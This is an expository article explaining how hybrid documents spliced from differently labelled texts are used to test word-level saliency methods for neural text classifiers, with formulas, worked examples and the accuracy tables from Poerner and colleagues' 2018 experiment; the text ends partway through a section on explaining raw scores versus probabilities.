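# Hybrid-document tests of saliency methods for text classifiers

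## Saliency methods and the lack of a known right answer

A text classifier is a trained model that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or one of twenty topics for messages on a discussion board. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a classifier made a decision by reading those numbers. Saliency methods are procedures for recovering the reason afterwards. They take a text and a class and score each word by how much it contributed to that class, and software usually displays the scores as coloured highlights. Nobody has a list of the correct scores, so saliency methods have to be tested indirectly. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) introduced hybrid-document tests, which measure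 the quality of saliency methods on texts spliced together from documents with different labels.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses as an illustration a sentence from a well-known collection of film reviews, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The sentence is labelled negative, but the classifier in the illustration gives the negative class a probability of only 0.18, so it wrongly classifies the sentence as positive. Suppose a saliency method highlights "handsome" most heavily. This amounts to a claim that "handsome" did more than any other word to push this classifier towards "positive". Whether the claim is true depends on the classifier, not on the merits of the film or the usual meaning of "handsome".

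Poerner and her co-authors write the score as φ(t, k, X), where X is the text, t a position in it and k a class. If φ is larger at one position than at another, the word there contributed more to the (actual or potential) decision to put X in class k. Each score is for a particular class, so "unfulfilling" can have a high score for "negative" and a low one for "positive". Scoring words this way also assumes that each one makes a separate contribution. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption and do not endorse it. In "not good", for example, it is unclear how much "not" contributes on its own.

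### The main families

A network first turns the word at position t into a list of numbers, its embedding eₜ. It then computes a raw score s(k) for each class from all the embeddings and converts these scores into probabilities. Some methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information, often all-zero embeddings.

| Method | Score of word t for class k | Can it be negative? |
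| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | ‖∂s(k)/∂eₜ‖, the length of the gradient vector | No |
| Gradient times input | eₜ · ∂s(k)/∂eₜ | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | (eₜ − baseline) · the average gradient on the straight line from baseline to text | Yes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | the part of s(k) that arrives at eₜ when one shares the score out backwards, layer by layer | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | the same, but sharing out the difference between s(k) for the text and s(k) for the baseline | Yes |
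| Omission | s(k) for the text minus s(k) for the text without word t | Yes |
| Occlusion | s(k) for the text minus s(k) with a baseline embedding in place of eₜ | Yes |
| LIME | the weight of word t in a simple linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text | Yes |

The gradient is a list of slopes that show how fast s(k) would change with a small change to each number in the embedding. An embedding may have 300 numbers, so a saliency method has to combine 300 slopes into one score, and how it combines them matters a good deal. The norm squares the slopes, adds them and takes the square root, which discards the sign. If "unfulfilling" is strong evidence against "positive", its slopes are steep and its norm is large, so it gets a bright highlight in a picture that is supposed to show the evidence for "positive". Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left absolute-value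 gradient maps out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* for this reason. Any test that looks only at the top-scored word puts the norm at a disadvantage, because that word may be the best evidence for a rival class. Methods in the same family can differ in whether they keep the sign. For example, Poerner and colleagues ran integrated gradients both with a dot product, which keeps the sign, and with a norm, which loses it.

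Integrated gradients addresses a different fault, saturation. When a network predicts a class with high confidence, a small change to the input may hardly change the score, so the slope is near zero even for a word that determined the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a single-input example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1 with baseline 0. Moving from the baseline to the input raises f by about 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, and so is gradient times input. Averaging the slope from 0 to 1, as integrated gradients does, gives 0.993. In general, integrated-gradients scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the text and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness.

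LRP starts at the output with the raw score of class k and works down. A unit j that holds relevance Rⱼ passes it to the units below in proportion to what each contributed to j's input:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε)

Here aᵢ is the activation of the lower unit, wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to j, zⱼ the total input to j, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. If j has relevance 6 and two lower units contributed 4 and −1 to its input, they receive relevance 8 and −2. A word's score is the sum of the relevance of the numbers in its embedding. DeepLIFT applies the same kind of rule to differences from the baseline.

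Some of these methods are mathematically equivalent under certain conditions. Ancona and colleagues proved that this version of LRP equals gradient times input when every nonlinearity in the network is a rectified linear unit (which outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through). LRP also equals DeepLIFT when the baseline is zero, the network has no additive constants, and its nonlinearities map zero to zero. They found that DeepLIFT is usually a good one-step approximation of integrated gradients, but the two gave different results on recurrent networks whose gates multiply signals together. Two methods can therefore agree because of their shared mathematics, and such agreement is not evidence that either is right.

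Omission and occlusion don't require gradients, and their scores are easy to interpret, but they handle redundancy poorly. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent" and either would have been enough, deleting one changes little, so both can score near zero. Poerner et al. therefore also deleted windows of three and seven words and averaged over every window that contained the word. Wider windows don't fully solve the problem, because the scores then depend heavily on the window size.

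LIME makes many copies of the text with random words masked or dropped, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output based on which words were present. The original sampling scheme ignores word order, so Poerner and her co-authors devised a variant called LIMSSE for networks that take order into account. It fits the linear model to 3,000 random substrings of one to six words each.

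### Different highlights on the same sentence

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four saliency methods on one film-review sentence and one sentiment classifier, a version of the language model BERT. The gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate certain people's names with good or bad reviews would find support for the suspicion or none, depending on the method they used.

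The results may conflict less than they seem to. A name that was strong evidence against the explained class would have both a large norm and a very low signed score, so those two results would be compatible. That would still not explain the middling score from integrated gradients.

The "eastwood" case is not unusual. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on strings of twenty tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance. They then recorded the token that each of six methods ranked highest. On strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient applied to ModernBERT ranked the first token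 highest far too often. With integrated gradients on the same task, the top-ranked tokens were spread more evenly over positions but were more often full stops than commas. These patterns were more consistent across ten training runs than random noise could explain.

The methods may not be responsible for all of this, since a classifier that has learned nothing useful may actually respond more to the first token. But the methods gave different patterns for the same classifier, so at least some of the pattern comes from the method. This is a concern for any test that relies on the single top-scored word.

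Saliency methods often disagree, mostly because they measure different things. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a toy forecast of capital in ten years' time from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. By the gradient, the second investment matters almost ten times as much as the first. But if 100,000 goes into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first supplies 105,000 of the total and the second 10,000, so gradient times input ranks the first higher. Both calculations are correct, but the gradient measures what an extra unit of money would add, while gradient times input measures how much of the total came from each investment. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only when the two methods share their baseline and other settings, and they think it would be strange if methods from different families did agree.

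That seems right, but it does not help the developer in the suspicious-name example, who has to choose a method to find out what the classifier relied on. One can check an attribution by hand for a linear formula with two terms, but Sarpong and Commey state that no ground-truth attribution exists for a neural network. Researchers have used stand-ins: human reasoning, gradients, the model's internal representations, changes in the predicted probability, and simpler substitute models. Bastings and colleagues observe that these led to different recommendations, and they still consider it an open question what the ground truth is.

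### Faithful or merely convincing

Asking people whether the highlights look right is a poor substitute for a known right answer, because an explanation can convince people without reflecting what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Researchers often conflate the two, but an explanation can have either one without the other.

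A word can be useful to a classifier even if a human annotator wouldn't consider it relevant to the topic. The 20 newsgroups corpus, a collection of messages from twenty online discussion groups, includes a message by Joel Kolstad in sci.electronics about measuring distance by radio. Poerner and her co-authors point out that "Kolstad" appears thirteen times in the corpus, eleven of them in sci.electronics posts, so the surname is excellent evidence of the topic for a classifier that learns from this corpus. When they ran LRP on one of their networks, it marked the surname as relevant. The human annotator of the same message had left it out, sensibly enough, since a surname has nothing to do with electronics. Scoring LRP against the annotator's list would count the surname as an error, even though it is probably the most informative word LRP highlighted.

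The "probably" is necessary because the count shows only that the network could have learned the name. LRP's highlight can't confirm that it did, because LRP is the method being tested.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. They also object to evaluating explanations against labels that people supply, because we must be able to explain a model's wrong decisions as well as its right ones. For example, a reader who knows that the film sentence is negative would underline "unfulfilling", but that word is very unlikely to be why the classifier labelled the sentence "positive".

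Even a method that helps users may not be faithful to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is mistaken. Users would learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, and they prefer tests that measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks over verdicts of faithful or unfaithful.

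### Testing without human judgement

One way to test a saliency method without human judgments is to delete the words it scores highest and check whether the classifier changes its decision. But a review with its five top-scored words removed is a broken text, and it may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier has to extrapolate on such an input, so its output may reflect the strangeness of the input and reveal little about how it handles ordinary text.

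A falling score after deletion is therefore ambiguous, since the deleted words may have mattered or the damage to the text may itself have lowered the score. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that the second effect can account for all of a method's apparent success. Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to train a new model on the altered data each time, but this takes a lot of computation, and the result then describes the new model rather than the original. Deletion tests also favour omission scores, which are themselves computed by deleting words. Several saliency methods have a similar problem because they run the classifier on unnatural inputs. Occlusion and LIME use damaged texts, and integrated gradients uses blends of embeddings that correspond to no text.

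*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced another test, the pointing game, in computer vision. A saliency method receives an image and the name of an object category present in it, and produces a map of scores over the image. If the highest point of the map falls on a labelled object of that category, or within 15 pixels of one, the method scores a hit. Otherwise it scores a miss. Accuracy is the share of hits, calculated for each category and then averaged across categories. Zhang and colleagues used 4,952 images from the PASCAL VOC07 collection and 40,137 from COCO. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on VOC07 and 27.7% on COCO, so 75% would be a modest score on VOC07 but a very high one on COCO, where their own best result was 53.8%.

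The pointing game is easy to run and needs no altered images, but the box around the object still reflects a human's idea of where the evidence should be. Sarpong and Commey object that scores of this kind mix plausibility with faithfulness. In one of Zhang and colleagues' failure cases, the map for a photograph peaked on the tap instead of the sink, which they attribute to taps and sinks often appearing together. If the classifier does recognise sinks by their taps, the map was faithful and should not have counted as a miss, much as with "Kolstad". Poerner and her co-authors nevertheless adapted the game to text, using the label of the document each sentence came from in place of the box.

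## How a hybrid document is built and scored

A hybrid document mixes sentences from positive and negative reviews, so a saliency method makes a detectable error if it explains a negative prediction by highlighting a word from a positive review. An ordinary negative review doesn't allow this check, because every word in it comes from a negative document. Poerner and colleagues build and score hybrid documents in seven steps.

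1. Train a classifier on ordinary, unspliced documents.
2. Split the test documents, which the classifier has not seen, into sentences. Record for every word the label of the document it came from (its source label).
3. Shuffle all the sentences and join them ten at a time. Each group of ten is a hybrid document.
4. Run the classifier on the hybrid and note the predicted class.
5. Discard the hybrid if none of its words has the predicted class as its source label.
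6. Run the saliency method for the predicted class and find the word with the highest score.
7. Count a hit if that word's source label is the predicted class, and a miss otherwise.

They applied this to the 20 newsgroups corpus of 18,846 posts, with headers, footers and quotations removed, and to 206,338 Yelp reviews from Pennsylvania. They treated reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and dropped the three-star reviews. On each collection they trained five neural networks of different designs. The networks correctly classified about 96% of unspliced Yelp test reviews and between 70% and 74% of newsgroup posts.

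A hybrid has no correct class. Nobody could say, for example, whether five sentences of praise and five of complaint make a positive review. The test doesn't need a correct class, because it concerns only the evidence for whatever class the classifier chose. For the pointing game on images, by contrast, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* took the category from human labels of the objects in the picture, whether or not the classifier would have chosen it.

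The discard rule removes hybrids on which every method must fail. If a classifier assigns a hybrid to the motorcycles group and none of the ten sentences comes from that group, any word a method picks counts as a miss. On Yelp this can happen only when all ten sentences share a label and the classifier chooses the other one, and Poerner and her co-authors discarded fewer than 0.1% of hybrids. It happens more often with the twenty newsgroup topics, because ten random sentences cover only about eight topics on average, and they discarded 14% to 20% of those hybrids. That left about 7,550 hybrids for each Yelp classifier and between 3,022 and 3,230 for each newsgroup classifier. The number varies because the classifiers make different predictions, but all the saliency methods applied to one classifier are tested on the same hybrids.

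### The hit formula

Poerner and colleagues define a hit as

hit(φ, X) = 𝕀[ y(X, rmax(X, φ)) = f(X) ]

Here X is the hybrid document, φ is the saliency method, and f(X) is the class that the classifier predicts for the whole hybrid. rmax(X, φ) is the position t of the word with the highest score φ(t, f(X), X), and y(X, t) is the source label of the word at position t. 𝕀[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

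Pointing accuracy is the number of hits divided by the number of hybrids kept:

accuracy(φ) = (1/N) · Σₙ hit(φ, Xₙ)

The sum runs over the N hybrids left after the discards. The text version pools all the hybrids, so common classes count for more than in the image version, which averages the accuracies of the separate categories.

With these sample sizes, the random choice of hybrids has little effect on the measured accuracy. The 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points either way for an accuracy of .85 on 3,100 hybrids, and about 0.7 for .90 on 7,550. These margins don't include variation from retraining the classifier.

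### A worked example

Take an invented hybrid of four short sentences, two from positive reviews and two from negative ones. Suppose the classifier predicts "positive", and two saliency methods give these scores for that class:

| Sentence | Source label | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dumplings were superb. | positive | the 0.0, dumplings 0.2, were 0.0, **superb 0.9** | the 0.1, dumplings 0.3, were 0.1, superb 0.8 |
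| Our waiter ignored us twice. | negative | our 0.0, waiter −0.2, ignored −0.7, us 0.0, twice −0.1 | our 0.1, waiter 0.3, **ignored 1.0**, us 0.1, twice 0.2 |
| We sat near the window. | positive | we 0.0, sat 0.0, near 0.1, the 0.0, window 0.1 | we 0.1, sat 0.1, near 0.1, the 0.1, window 0.2 |
| Parking was easy. | negative | parking 0.1, was 0.0, easy 0.5 | parking 0.2, was 0.1, easy 0.6 |

Method A scores position 4, "superb", highest. That word comes from a positive review, which matches the prediction, so A gets a hit. Method B scores position 7, "ignored", highest. That word comes from a negative review, so B gets a miss. B behaves like a gradient norm, which does not show whether a word counts for or against the class.

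One of the hybrids that Poerner and colleagues print contains sentences about faith, cars and a shooting by Armenians, and the classifier assigned it to talk.politics.mideast. The gradient norm missed because its top-scoring word, "denominational", came from one of the sentences about religion. A version of LIMSSE scored a hit because its top word was in the Middle East sentence.

The table also contains two words that could make the score misleading. If method A had given "easy" its top score, it would have missed because that sentence comes from a negative review, even though "easy" may well be good evidence for "positive". If it had chosen "window", it would have scored a hit, although a window seat seems to be poor evidence for "positive". The result on a single hybrid therefore means little. The design assumes that the most relevant input for a class usually lies in a fragment from a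 document with that label.

### What random pointing would score

The random baseline picks the top word uniformly at random. Its chance of a hit on a hybrid is the share of words whose source label is the predicted class. In the example above, 9 of the 17 words come from positive reviews, so the chance is 53%. The baseline's expected hit rate over a test set is the average of these shares.

To see what it should be for two classes, suppose that both are equally common, that all sentences have the same length, and that the classifier sides with the majority of the ten sentences. The number of positive sentences then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in ten coin tosses:

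| Split of the ten sentences | Probability | Share of words in the predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 50% |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 60% |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 70% |
| 8–2 | 8.8% | 80% |
| 9–1 | 2.0% | 90% |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 100% |

Multiplying each share by its probability and adding the products gives 62.3%, which is how often a method that uses no information about the classifier would be right.

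Poerner and her co-authors measured .66 to .70 on Yelp, depending on the classifier. The most likely reason for the difference is that most Yelp reviews are favourable. Liu (2020), in *Yelp Review Rating Prediction*, counted about five million restaurant reviews, of which 66% had four or five stars and 21% had one or two. Without the three-star reviews, about 75% are positive. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, found that negative reviews tend to be longer than positive ones, with sentences of similar length. Negative reviews therefore contain more sentences each, and the positive share of sentences should be below 75%. By the calculation above, a share of 65% would give a baseline of 67.5%, in the middle of the measured range, while 75% would give 75.5%, which is above it.

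This is a rough reconstruction. Uneven sentence lengths would probably raise the baseline, because one long sentence can supply much of the text and also influence the classifier's prediction. The baseline would be lower if a few strongly worded sentences sometimes outweighed the rest of the document in that prediction.

Random pointing, the baseline, scored .19 to .22. With twenty topics, it would score 1/20, or .05, if the predicted class had nothing to do with the text, but the classifier chose that class because of the words in the hybrid. The discard rule also guarantees that at least one of the ten sentences has the predicted label, so with sentences of equal length the chance of a hit is at least 10%.

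How far the baseline rises above 10% depends on how the classifier chooses a topic. If it followed one sentence picked at random, that sentence would supply a tenth of the words, and each of the other nine would have a 1 in 20 chance of sharing its label, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%. If it always chose the topic with the most sentences, the baseline would be 21.8%, because when ten sentences fall at random into twenty equally common topics, the largest group has 2.18 sentences on average. The measured values are near 21.8%. The match is partly luck, since newsgroup sentences vary greatly in length, but it suggests that a baseline four times as high as 1/20 needs no special explanation.

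Shuffling also means that any sentence can come first, so a method that always pointed to the first word of a hybrid would do about as well as random pointing. The bias towards the first token that Kamp and colleagues observed in saliency methods therefore does not raise scores here. In photographs, by contrast, the main object is often in the middle, so always pointing at the centre can score well.

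### Correcting for chance

Because the baselines differ so much, raw accuracies on Yelp and on 20 newsgroups are not comparable. One can put them on a common scale with a chance-corrected score:

corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The score is 0 for a method that does no better than random pointing and 1 for a method that always hits. An accuracy of .90 becomes .69 when the baseline is .68, and .88 when the baseline is .20. A negative score means the method did worse than chance. This can happen if a method highlights strong evidence for any class, since much of that evidence in a two-class hybrid supports the other class.

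Poerner et al. report the random baseline with the other results but do not correct the scores for it. The correction formula is common elsewhere. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand audiovisual art, applies it to multiple-choice questions with different numbers of options, using a baseline of 1/K for K options. *NeuralBench* (2026), which compares models of brain recordings, instead subtracts the measured score of a dummy model. A measured baseline is better for hybrid documents, because 1/K, with K as the number of classes, would be .50 on Yelp and .05 on 20 newsgroups, both far too low.

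The correction treats 1 as the best possible score, but even a perfectly faithful method may not reach it. Sometimes the strongest evidence for "positive" is in a sentence from a negative review, and a faithful method that points to that sentence is counted as wrong. *NeuralBench* notes a similar limit for brain recordings, where noise makes a perfect score impossible.

### The designers' case

Poerner and colleagues' main practical argument for the test is that it needs no annotation beyond the classifier's training labels. They also scored the methods against an existing benchmark in which a person had listed the relevant words of each document. It had 188 documents from two of the twenty newsgroups, and 137 to 150 were left after they removed those that each classifier got wrong. The lists did not always match the documents, so they counted a document word as relevant if it formed the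 beginning or end of a listed word. The hybrid test gave them at least twenty times as many cases, and anyone with a labelled collection can repeat it in another language or subject.

The argument they consider more important is that a good saliency method should reflect what the classifier relies on, which may differ from what people rely on, as with the surname "Kolstad". In a similar case on their conference poster, a classifier assigned a hybrid to comp.windows.x, a group about window software, and both occlusion and LRP highlighted parts of a postal address in Dortmund. The address occurs only in posts from that group. A human annotator would be unlikely to list a German postcode as evidence about software, so a human benchmark would penalise the highlight. In the hybrid test, a top score on the address counts as a hit because the source label depends on where the sentence came from,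 not on its topic.

The test's weak point is its assumption that each sentence shares the label of the review it came from. Poerner and her co-authors acknowledge that a positive review may contain negative sentences and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. When Aithal and Tan trained classifiers on whole reviews and ran them on single sentences, the classifiers labelled on average only 73.1% of the sentences in negative reviews as negative. Some of the rest were probably neutral sentences, which the classifiers had to label as positive or negative. The figure also overstates the problem for the hybrid test, which depends on the single strongest word among ten sentences, not on a typical sentence.

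Poerner and her co-authors conclude that absolute accuracies should be taken "with a grain of salt", but that comparisons between methods remain valid. They don't explain why, but presumably it's because a misleading source label should hurt all methods alike.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose that in a fraction e of hybrids the strongest evidence has the wrong source label. Suppose also that a method finds the strongest evidence with probability q, and otherwise lands on a random word, which is a hit with probability b. Then

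accuracy = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)b

As long as 1 − e is larger than b, a higher q means a higher accuracy, so accuracy still ranks the methods correctly. But the gaps between methods shrink as the baseline b rises. With e = 0.1 and a baseline of .20, a perfect method scores .90 and one that finds the evidence half the time scores .55. With a baseline of .68, the same two methods score .90 and .79. Two-class hybrids therefore show only a small difference between good and mediocre methods, even when they rank them correctly.

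The argument's weakest point is the model's assumption that all methods fail in the same way. When one method fails, it may tend to pick a neighbour of the right word, while another may pick a word from anywhere in the text. The neighbour is usually in the same sentence and has the same source label, so the first method still scores a hit. The two methods could therefore find the right word equally often and still have very different accuracies.

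### What the score leaves out

A hit requires only the right source label, so the score does not measure precision within a sentence. In the worked example, a method that gave its top score to "the" in "The dumplings were superb" would do as well as one that chose "superb".

The score also depends only on the highest-scoring word. Method A's other sixteen scores could be random numbers no higher than 0.9, and its result would be the same. A user who looks at a highlighted text, however, sees all of those scores. Poerner and her co-authors describe a hybrid Yelp review on which LRP and a version of LIMSSE both scored hits. The LRP explanation looked "cleaner" to them because it concentrated the relevance on fewer words, but pointing accuracy does not measure that. The image version has the same limit, because a method can score a hit without highlighting the whole object.

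Using only the top word makes the comparison between methods fairer. The methods compute their scores differently, so the sizes of those scores are not comparable. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten does not change which word scores highest, so the methods do not need to be put on a common scale.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) makes the opposite choice and counts every word when it scores methods for language models that generate text. Each test input joins an item from a collection of questions about stories to one from a collection of science questions. The score rewards a method for placing attribution on the evidence in the second part and penalises attribution on the first. Counting every word requires normalising each method's scores before comparing them. The test also uses two other language models to mark the evidence, which brings back the annotation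 that Poerner and her co-authors set out to avoid.

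## What the 2018 experiment found

Poerner and colleagues tested twenty versions of saliency methods on hybrid documents. LIMSSE, their own variant of LIME, had the highest pointing accuracy on eight of the ten classifiers, and LRP and DeepLIFT were usually a few points behind. The gradient norm did about as well as random pointing on most of the Yelp classifiers, and clearly worse on one.

The five networks for each corpus had these designs:

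- The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal memory. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals, control what enters the memory and what stays in it.
- The QGRU and the QLSTM are "quasi-recurrent" versions of these. They compute new memory contents from windows of five words and have a simpler recurrent step.
- The CNN, a convolutional network, slides 150 filters over windows of five words and keeps only each filter's largest response anywhere in the text.

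All five classifiers are small by current standards, with one main layer on top of ready-made word embeddings. None is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the experiment ranked the methods on an older generation of classifiers. The test works with any design. For example, *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) applies the same hit rule with "human" and "machine" as the source labels.

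### How LIMSSE scores words

LIMSSE stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Substring-based Explanations. It needs only the classifier's outputs, and it works in four steps.

1. Pick a length from one to six words and a starting position, both at random, and cut that substring out of the document.
2. Run the classifier on the substring alone and record its output for the class in question.
3. Repeat until there are 3,000 substrings.
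4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the positions the substring covered. The weight of each position is the score of the word there.

Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a raw score of 3.0 for "positive", "were" a score of 0.1, and "were superb" a score of 3.1. The linear model fits these three results exactly with a weight of 3.0 for "superb" and 0.1 for "were". In a hybrid of 150 words, each word would appear in about 70 of the 3,000 substrings, so the fit has plenty of data for every position.

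LIMSSE also differs from the original LIME in how it weights samples. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave more weight to the samples closest to the full text. LIMSSE does not weight samples by closeness, and every substring is far from the full document anyway. Its scores therefore describe how the classifier reacts to short fragments, and it never runs the classifier on the whole hybrid to compute them.

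Poerner and colleagues compared three loss functions, which differ in what the linear model has to predict. Two of them minimise a squared error:

Σₙ (zₙ · v − o(k, Zₙ))²

Here Zₙ is the nth substring, zₙ has a 1 for each position the substring covers and a 0 for every other position, v is the list of weights, and o is either the raw score or the probability of class k. The third, the black-box version, is a logistic regression that predicts only whether the classifier assigns the substring to class k. Averaged over the five classifiers, the accuracies were:

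| LIMSSE version | Yelp | 20 newsgroups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | .93 | .86 |
| Probability | .88 | .86 |
| Black-box | .82 | .80 |

The black-box version treats a substring that the classifier barely labels positive the same as one it labels positive with high confidence. It therefore loses information about which evidence is strongest, which matters a good deal in a test that uses only the top word. It is still useful when a classifier returns only a label.

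### Accuracies on the two corpora

The tables give the results for the main methods. Here, LIMSSE, the gradient methods, LRP and occlusion (masking one word at a time) explain the raw score, while DeepLIFT explains the score's difference from the baseline.

| Yelp | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM | CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIMSSE | .94 | .94 | .93 | .93 | .91 |
| LRP | .92 | .87 | .91 | .84 | .86 |
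| DeepLIFT | .91 | .89 | .94 | .85 | .87 |
| Gradient times input | .88 | .85 | .81 | .77 | .86 |
| Occlusion | .80 | .71 | .74 | .84 | .61 |
| Gradient norm | .61 | .68 | .67 | .70 | .68 |
| Random baseline | .69 | .67 | .70 | .69 | .66 |

| 20 newsgroups | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM | CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIMSSE | .85 | .87 | .83 | .86 | .89 |
| LRP | .82 | .83 | .79 | .85 | .89 |
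| DeepLIFT | .82 | .83 | .78 | .84 | .89 |
| Gradient times input | .79 | .76 | .59 | .72 | .89 |
| Occlusion | .78 | .73 | .60 | .77 | .82 |
| Gradient norm | .45 | .47 | .25 | .33 | .79 |
| Random baseline | .20 | .19 | .22 | .22 | .21 |

On the GRU, LIMSSE's chance-corrected score is .81 on both Yelp, (.94 − .69) / (1 − .69), and the newsgroups, (.85 − .20) / (1 − .20). Its raw accuracy is higher on Yelp because the baseline is higher there. LRP on the QLSTM had similar raw accuracies on Yelp (.84) and the newsgroups (.85), but these correct to .48 and .81. The gradient norm's .61 on the Yelp GRU is below the baseline and corrects to −.26.

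LIMSSE came first on eight classifiers, beating the best other method by one to four points. The exceptions were the Yelp LSTM, where DeepLIFT won by a point, and the Yelp CNN, where a version of integrated gradients won with .96, the highest accuracy in the experiment. The one-point differences are too small to mean much. Each classifier's results also come from a single trained network, so it is unclear how much retraining would change the order.

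The differences lower in the ranking are much larger. On the newsgroup LSTM, replacing gradient times input with LRP raises accuracy from .59 to .79. Poerner and colleagues recommend LIMSSE, LRP and DeepLIFT for tasks of this kind, and consider gradient times input (simple or integrated) a good alternative on CNNs and possibly GRUs.

LRP and DeepLIFT differ by at most three points on Yelp and at most one on the newsgroups. On the CNN, LRP and gradient times input have identical accuracies on both corpora. Both results are expected, given the mathematical links between these methods.

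### Why the gradient norm failed

Poerner and colleagues say the norm did poorly because it discards the sign of the evidence. This explanation fits Yelp well, where a word that strongly supports one class also counts strongly against the other. A method that picked strong words from the two classes equally often would score about 50%, well below the random baseline.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) found the same weakness with a different test. It used an LSTM that sorted film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. When the LSTM misclassified a sentence, the researchers deleted up to five words, starting with those that scored lowest for the correct class. If a method gives its lowest scores to evidence against the correct class, these deletions should help the LSTM correct its prediction. Deleting words by gradient norm corrected fewer predictions than deleting words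 at random. The gradient norm seems to give its lowest scores to unimportant words, such as stop words, rather than to evidence against the class.

The missing sign explains the newsgroup results less well. With twenty topics, a word about hockey is strong evidence for the hockey group but need not be strong evidence against Middle East politics, so ignoring the sign should do less damage. The norm did score .79 on the CNN, but it scored only .25 on the LSTM, three points above chance. Gradient times input, which keeps the sign, reached only .59 there. Something seems to be wrong with the LSTM's gradients themselves.

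### Saturation and gates

Poerner and colleagues suspected that saturation made gradient times input do worse on the LSTM. An LSTM's memory can grow without limit, and the network passes it through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For large inputs tanh is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero even if the memory determined the decision. A GRU's memory always stays between −1 and 1, where tanh is closer to a straight line. Consistent with this explanation, gradient times input did better on the GRU, scoring .79.

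Integrated gradients is designed to address saturation, so it should have solved the problem if saturation were the only cause. On the newsgroup LSTM, it raised accuracy only slightly, from .59 to .60 for the raw score and to .62 for the probability. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the 50 steps they used to approximate the integral may have been too few. One could check this by adding up the word scores, since their sum would probably violate completeness if 50 steps were too few. Without this check, the saturation explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

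LRP and DeepLIFT did much better on the LSTM, partly because of how they treat its gates. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed that where the network multiplies a signal by a gate, all the relevance should go to the signal. The 2018 experiment used this rule for both methods. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* compared it with three other ways of dividing the relevance between gate and signal, and in the deletion test those three were almost equivalent to random deletion. A developer who uses another version of LRP on an LSTM therefore can't count on the good results in the tables.

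The same is true of DeepLIFT. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, note that its inventors did not design it for networks that multiply signals, and that the 2018 version relies on LRP's gate rule. They also left integrated gradients out of their own comparison, partly because it had done worse than LRP in the 2018 experiment. It did do worse on the four recurrent and quasi-recurrent newsgroup classifiers, by 19 points on the LSTM. But on Yelp, integrated gradients for the raw score beat LRP on three of the five classifiers (.90 against .87 on the QGRU, for example), so the case for dropping it was weaker than they suggest.

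Cell decomposition, which works only on gated networks, also had uneven results. It credits each word with the change the word makes to the part of the memory that survives to the end of the text. On Yelp it scored .92 on the LSTM but .79 on the GRU. Poerner and colleagues advise against using it because it tracks information only along the additive route through the memory, while a GRU also carries information along a multiplicative one.

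### Two classes and one difference

On Yelp, it made a large difference whether a method explained the raw score or the probability. On the CNN, gradient times input scored .86 for the raw score and .95 for the probability, and integrated gradients scored .87 and .96. On the newsgroup CNN, explaining the probability instead of the raw score lowered gradient times input from .89 to .81.

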